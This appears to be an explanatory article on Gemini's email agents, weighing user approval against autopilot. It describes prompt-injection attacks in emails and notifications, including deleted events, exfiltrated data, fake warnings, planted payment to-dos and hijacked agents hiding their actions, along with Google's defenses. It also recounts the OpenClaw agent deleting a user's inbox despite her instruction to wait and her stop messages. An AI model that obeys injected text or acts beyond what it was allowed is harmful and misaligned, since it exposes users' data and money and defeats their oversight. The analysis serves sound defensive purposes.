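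| What Gemini does | Writes a to-do and perhaps a draft | Picks a time, then sends the reply and moves the event once Alex agrees | Picks a time, sends the reply and moves the event |
| Where Alex can stop it | At any point before clicking "Send" | By declining a request or stopping the task | By pausing or deleting the rule before the email arrives |

Alex can undo only some of these actions. A calendar event is easy to move back, but if Gemini has emailed the guests about the change, it can't take back that email, according to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*. To change a reply already sent to the dentist, Alex would have to write again and hope the office still had another time.

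Phone calls make approval harder. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that Woodward asked Gemini to book an early Friday service appointment for his minivan. Gemini called two dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a time and added it to his calendar, all in under five minutes. The article doesn't mention a pause for Woodward to approve the time, though he may in effect have approved it in advance by asking for early Friday. A receptionist is unlikely to hold the line while Gemini waits for Alex to answer a question, so Alex would have to mention the soccer practice before the call.

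The dentist's office can stop the process too. Gemini says at the start of a call that it is an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls.

### How OpenAI's and Meta's agents compare

Google's main rivals also launched personal agents in 2026. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, in September and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can proactively browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts a person connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). A Dot with access to Alex's mail could therefore notice the dentist's email and start working on it by itself, though tasks would start only if Alex asked or had set up a schedule.

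An agent that starts a task without being asked can still check with the user before finishing it. For example, a Dot could choose Tuesday unprompted, then check with Alex before replying. This might be more useful than autopilot and nearly as safe as approval.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with the company's agent, Muse, in a month and a half (CNA, October 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Muse can shop for people, but that doesn't show whether it can buy things without asking.

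Websites may block or limit any of these agents, even when a user has given them permission to act. Steele noted that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced limits on AI agents. If a dentist's booking site blocked agents, Alex would have to make the appointment in person or by phone.

### Whether users should approve every step

Barnes argued for going slowly to protect users' trust. He told Lichtenberg that Google earns trust over many years but that "it can be lost very quickly", and he treated news stories about agents deleting people's inboxes as a warning. Gmail's size strengthens his argument. If each of its 3 billion users let it send one email a day automatically, and 1 in 10,000 went wrong, Gmail would send 300,000 bad emails a day.

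Barnes described some users as eager to try risky new tools, others as unsure what relationship they want with AI, and others as wanting a particular problem solved. Requiring approval suits the unsure group well, because they can see what Gemini proposes before deciding whether to trust it. Google could also learn from refusals, since each one may point to a mistake that autopilot would have made.

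Google has been less cautious outside Gmail. It expanded Tasks to about 190 markets a little over six months after announcing it, and Tasks can send email from the same accounts that Barnes wants to protect. People have to open the Gemini app and ask for something to use Tasks, while a button in AI Inbox would appear beside mail they were already reading. That is a reason for more care with the button, but a mistaken email from Tasks would be just as harmful.

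The argument against requiring approval for every action is that checking takes time. Suppose Alex needs three minutes to deal with the dentist's email by hand. Checking Gemini's proposal properly means opening the email and the calendar, which takes 90 seconds, so Alex saves only half the time. Alex could tap "Confirm all" in five seconds instead, but would miss the clash with soccer practice.

Autopilot takes no time until something goes wrong. Say that each mistake takes 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, to sort out, and that a careful check would catch every one. If p is the chance that Gemini makes a mistake, autopilot costs Alex less time on average when

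p × 1,800 < 90

This holds when p is below 5%. If a mistake takes five hours to sort out, autopilot is better only when p is below 0.5%. Some mistakes, such as sending medical records to the wrong person, are too serious to measure by the time they take to fix.

For most people, the time at stake is small. Wilson cited a Yahoo figure that the average overwhelmed person takes action on fewer than five emails a day. At 90 seconds each, careful approval would take less than seven and a half minutes a day, compared with up to 15 minutes by hand. A busy manager with 60 such emails would spend an hour and a half a day approving actions and would have much more reason to want autopilot.

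Both arguments are right about some emails, so it makes sense to give permission by type of email, as Barnes's phrase "emails like this" suggests. Alex could let Gemini confirm routine checkups automatically but require approval for anything that involves money, health records or someone new. To choose well, Alex would need to know how often Gemini gets each type wrong, but Google has not published those figures for Tasks. Woodward wrote that the company had tested it extensively to minimize mistakes but that "we haven't eliminated all of them".

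## What can go wrong when an assistant reads and acts on mail

A stranger's email can mislead Gemini, and Gemini can also lose track of what its user wants. In AI Inbox, either failure produces a bad suggestion that someone still has to act on before it causes harm. An assistant that can send email, delete it and make payments can cause that harm directly.

### Why email is exposed

A language model processes its instructions and the material it is working on as a single sequence of text. When Gemini prepares AI Inbox, it presumably receives Google's instructions for finding tasks along with the user's emails. It has no fully reliable way to tell Google's instructions from the text of the emails, so it may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

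Email suits attackers because anyone who knows an address can send text for the model to read. An email can contain words that a mail program doesn't display but a model still reads, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the recipient, who may never see them.

### What researchers did to Gemini in 2025

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used their own accounts to demonstrate 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's assistants. Each started with an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document containing hostile text. The text usually took effect when the user asked Gemini something ordinary, such as what meetings were coming up. Depending on the attack, Gemini deleted calendar events, sent the subject lines of emails to an outside server, or opened the windows of an apartment with connected devices.

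The researchers rated 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, based on how much harm an attack could do and how easy it is to carry out. An attacker needed little more than the victim's email address. The rating doesn't measure how often the attacks worked.

Gmail's email summaries had a similar weakness. A researcher reported to Mozilla's bug-bounty program for AI tools that hidden text in an email could make Gemini add a false security warning that seemed to come from Google, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025). Google said it had seen no sign of attackers using the trick, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. The researcher's finding is the most relevant to AI Inbox, which also shows people Gemini's account of an email before the email itself.

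Nassi and colleagues had reported their attacks to Google in February 2025. By late June, Google said it had added more confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and better detection of hostile text. Its statement called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on the working product. The researchers also relied on judgment when they estimated that a full set of defenses would reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

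Their paper also warned about assistants that process incoming messages automatically. Most of the 2025 attacks needed the user to ask Gemini about mail or meetings first. AI Inbox removes that step, because Gemini prepares the page without a request.

### What newer tests found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models in simulated tasks. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the model's final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%).

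In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile message disguised as marketing got the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user saw no sign of this in the summary. A similar attack on AI Inbox would be very hard to notice, because a missing to-do has no source link to check.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound, since participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less, but they can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

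1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a substantial risk if an attacker keeps trying. At 8.5% per attempt, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 0.5% the chance would be about 10%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, and in practice Gmail might start sending the attacker's mail to spam after the first few.

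Google has released newer models since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they aren't necessarily safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, found that attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the models it covered, and 41.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, one of Google's smaller models. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was also 8.4%, but its score on its real task fell from 75% to 52.6% while under attack.

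Neither the competition nor *INFUSE* tested Gmail itself, where Google adds filters around the model. Google also hasn't said exactly which version of Gemini now runs AI Inbox.

Researchers have kept finding ways to attack Google's finished products, though. In June 2026, the security company SafeBreach, where Yair works, showed that phone notifications could manipulate Gemini when it summarized them aloud, according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Vos notifications WhatsApp peuvent-elles retourner Google Gemini contre vous ?*. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that the notifications could come from ordinary apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Hidden text in emails could also add fake security alerts to summaries by Microsoft's Copilot, according to Underhill (2026) in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*.

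A lab test by the security company Forcepoint shows what a corrupted to-do might look like. The company ran a normal email and a doctored one through a summarizer ten times each. All ten summaries of the doctored email gave a false amount and a false date, and none mentioned the real deadline or the real contact. The summarizer had no protection and wasn't Gemini, so the attack's success rate doesn't carry over to Gmail, but the kind of error does, since people read a to-do for its amounts and dates.

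Some attackers have targeted AI assistants outside the lab. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign analyzed by the email-security company Barracuda. One email combined an ordinary trap for the human reader with hidden text that could make an AI assistant call the message legitimate or urgent. Another, an invoice email, told the AI to add a fake "priority action" changing a supplier's payment details, which is much like planting a false task in the user's to-do list. Barracuda sells protection against such emails and didn't say how common they are.

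No one appears to have published an attack on AI Inbox itself, but this is only mildly reassuring because the product is new and researchers outside the United States can't use it.

### Google's defenses

*Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025) describes Google's protections for Gemini, and *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026) updates that account. Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, wrote that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

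The first defense is a set of classifiers that look for hostile instructions in emails and files and remove the suspect content before Gemini answers. If all of the content looks hostile, the user gets no answer. Google also says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but this figure covers mail in general and doesn't measure how many prompt injections the classifiers catch. The classifiers can presumably also flag legitimate mail. If one mistook a real email from Maya's coach for an attack, Alex might never get the to-do.

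Google then tries to make Gemini itself harder to mislead. It surrounds the content with reminders to stick to the user's task and trains Gemini on examples of attacks. Google collects these examples from its own testers and outside researchers, then generates many variations on them. Gavish says the training has lowered the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at normal work, but doesn't give the rate. The only percentage in the April post is a 75% increase in Google's production of practice data.

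Other defenses limit what happens if Gemini is misled anyway. Gemini's answers don't load images from outside addresses, because a request for an image can carry private data out. Google also checks links and replaces dangerous ones with the words "suspicious link removed". This would stop a false to-do from leading to a known scam site, but it wouldn't help if the to-do was to phone a number or pay into a bank account.

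Gemini asks the user to confirm risky actions. In Google's example, someone tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found and waits. Google also limits which tools Gemini may use one after another, but doesn't say what the rules are. Such a rule might stop Gemini from sending a message right after reading a stranger's email. When Google blocks something, it shows a notice with a link to more information.

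Google tests these defenses by running simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with each defense on and then off. That is the right experiment, but neither post gives the results or mentions AI Inbox.

### A false to-do compared with a false action

Suppose a fraudster emails Alex an invoice that imitates one from Alex's plumber, and hidden text in it gets past Google's filters. AI Inbox might then show a to-do in bold, "Pay the plumber $420 using the new account details", between two real ones. Many people have learned to distrust strange emails but have had much less practice questioning a to-do list from Google, where the fake item looks and reads like the previous day's correct suggestions.

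Alex still has to make the payment, so there is time to notice the fraud. Alex can follow the link to the source email and check the sender's address, but an attacker who has broken into the plumber's real account would pass that check. Calling the plumber on a number Alex already has is safer.

An agent could act before Alex has considered the action. If Gemini can both read the mailbox and send messages, hostile text in an email could in principle get it to forward a bank statement. No to-do would appear for Alex to review, and Alex couldn't get the statement back once it had left the account. Tasks in Gemini should ask for confirmation before sending, so the attack would have to bypass that step or get Alex to approve the message.

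A planted to-do could help with that, because a request to approve a payment to the plumber's new account looks expected if Alex has already read in AI Inbox that the plumber's details have changed. The unreleased button for handing a to-do to Gemini could make this worse. One of the hidden labels that Gangwar found in the Gmail app is for a task prompt, "Accomplish this Task", which suggests that Gmail would pass the to-do to Gemini as a request from the user. Hostile text from a stranger's email would then reach the agent with Alex's authority. Google could prevent this by having the agent treat the to-do as untrusted, and it may well plan to.

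### Which filters reduce exposure

Some of the rules about what AI Inbox reads also protect it, whether or not Google designed them for that.

| What AI Inbox does | Effect on a hostile email |
|---|---|
| Skips spam | Stops many mass attacks, but not a message that Gmail takes for normal mail |
| Reads only the Primary tab | Removes attacks dressed up as marketing, but not ones that look like personal mail |
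| Doesn't support attachments | Should keep out hostile text inside a PDF, but not text in the email itself |
| Skips archived and deleted mail | Helps only after the user has dealt with the email |
| Favors people the user knows | May push a stranger's email down, but helps an attacker using a friend's account |

The email in the Barracuda campaign had a trusted spam score, came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence. Filters based on reputation let it through. A careful attacker would probably aim for Gmail's Primary tab, since people read their mail there.

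These filters become less effective as AI Inbox gradually expands. It can now draw on Calendar and other Google apps, so hostile text might also arrive in a meeting invitation, one of the routes Nassi and colleagues used.

### The agent that deleted an inbox

Summer Yue's case did not involve an attack. Yue works at Meta on AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent with no connection to Google. The commands it ran show that the mailbox was a Gmail account.

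Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a user's account of asking OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She had told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk. In one of its notes to itself, it proposed trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of messages to keep.

Yue was following along on her phone. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept going. She wrote that she "had to RUN" to the computer hosting it, "like I was defusing a bomb".

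She blames the size of her inbox. A language model can hold only so much text at once, so during a long job the software replaces earlier text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait. She had come to trust the method after using it for weeks without trouble on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, but that inbox was too small to cause the failure.

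It is less clear why her messages didn't stop OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware reported that readers had pointed out a built-in command, the single word "stop". Yue's messages contained other words, such as "STOP OPENCLAW", so the software may have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. If so, users had to know the exact command, which they could easily forget while watching their mail disappear. Yue called it a rookie mistake.

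Lichtenberg published his interview with Barnes 11 days after Willison's post. He asked about agents deleting inboxes without naming Yue, but hers was the obvious case. Fortune (2026) had just described her as "the most talked about person at Meta" for a day.

This is one person's diagnosis of one failure, but it points to the difference between telling a model not to do something and making it unable to. Yue's rule existed only as a sentence in a conversation, and the model could lose it. If OpenClaw had been able to read mail but not delete it, losing the sentence wouldn't have mattered. Google seems to have chosen the more reliable kind of safeguard. Gavish lists user confirmation among the defenses that a central policy system controls, so Gemini shouldn't be able to lose the requirement during a long task. However, it protects only the actions Google has chosen to include.

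### When approval works

Approval works best when the user sees exactly what will happen and knows enough to judge it. The confirmation for Saturday's events works well because it names each event and the user knows which ones matter. A prompt like "Tidy up 340 old messages?" works badly because nobody can judge it without opening the messages.

It also matters who writes the approval question, because if hostile text has misled Gemini, its description of the action may be misleading too. The successful attacks in the competition show that models can do one thing and report another. A safer approval screen would take the recipient, the amount and the full text directly from the action that is about to run. Checking agents' activity logs afterward is a poor substitute, since Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

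People also stop reading an assistant's requests carefully. If the last 100 were fine, checking the next one feels like a waste of time, and usually it is. Weeks with the test inbox had the same effect even on Yue, whose job is AI safety.

Users can catch more harmful actions when an assistant asks for approval less often. As an invented example, suppose an assistant takes 20 actions a day and that 10 of its actions over a year would be harmful, nine of them messages or payments and one a wrongly archived email. If it asks about all 20, a weary user might read one request in ten properly and catch one harmful action. If it asks only about the two messages or payments it proposes each day, the user might read eight in ten and catch about seven. The assistant would still wrongly archive the email, but the user can move it back. The result depends entirely on how much more carefully people read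 when they see fewer requests, which Google would have to measure in its own products.

Nassi and colleagues suggest that the assistant work out what it would do with and without the outside content, and ask the user only if the two differ. This should suit a request such as "turn on the lights", which no email ought to affect. It suits mail less well, because an email is often supposed to change what Gemini does, as when a dentist's office proposes a new time. The assistant would therefore ask the user about nearly every useful task.

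### Undo, permissions and limits

Approval matters less for actions that people can reverse. Nassi and colleagues recommend that assistants report what they have done and let the user undo it. They also suggest a countdown with a cancel button before an action runs, but only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to catch the attack.

For mail, the limits could depend on how hard each action is to undo:

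| Action | Can the user undo it? | A reasonable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Archive an email | Yes, easily | Allow it, and list what moved |
| Delete many emails | Usually, while they are still in Trash | Cap the number, and never empty Trash |
| Move a meeting with guests | Only partly, since the guests have heard | Ask first |
| Reply to a known contact | No, apart from a few seconds after sending | Show the full text and ask |
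| Send files or money to someone new | Rarely | Always ask, and show the recipient separately |

A cap on deletions would have helped Yue even after OpenClaw lost her instruction. If it had been required to pause after 20 deletions, she would have had time to reach the computer, or would at least have kept most of her inbox.

Narrow permissions help against both a hostile email and a forgetful assistant. An assistant that only suggests to-dos needs permission to read mail but not to send it, and one that drafts replies can let the user send them. Nassi and colleagues advise people to switch off connections they don't use, but don't think safety should depend on this, since most users aren't security experts. For Alex, that could mean connecting Calendar to Tasks but leaving Gmail out, and answering the dentist by hand.

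If an assistant has any way to pass on what it reads, it can expose private information even without deleting or changing anything. A deleted email can be restored and a canceled checkup rebooked, but a medical result can't be made private again once a stranger has read it. The strictest limits should therefore apply to what the assistant can send outside the account.
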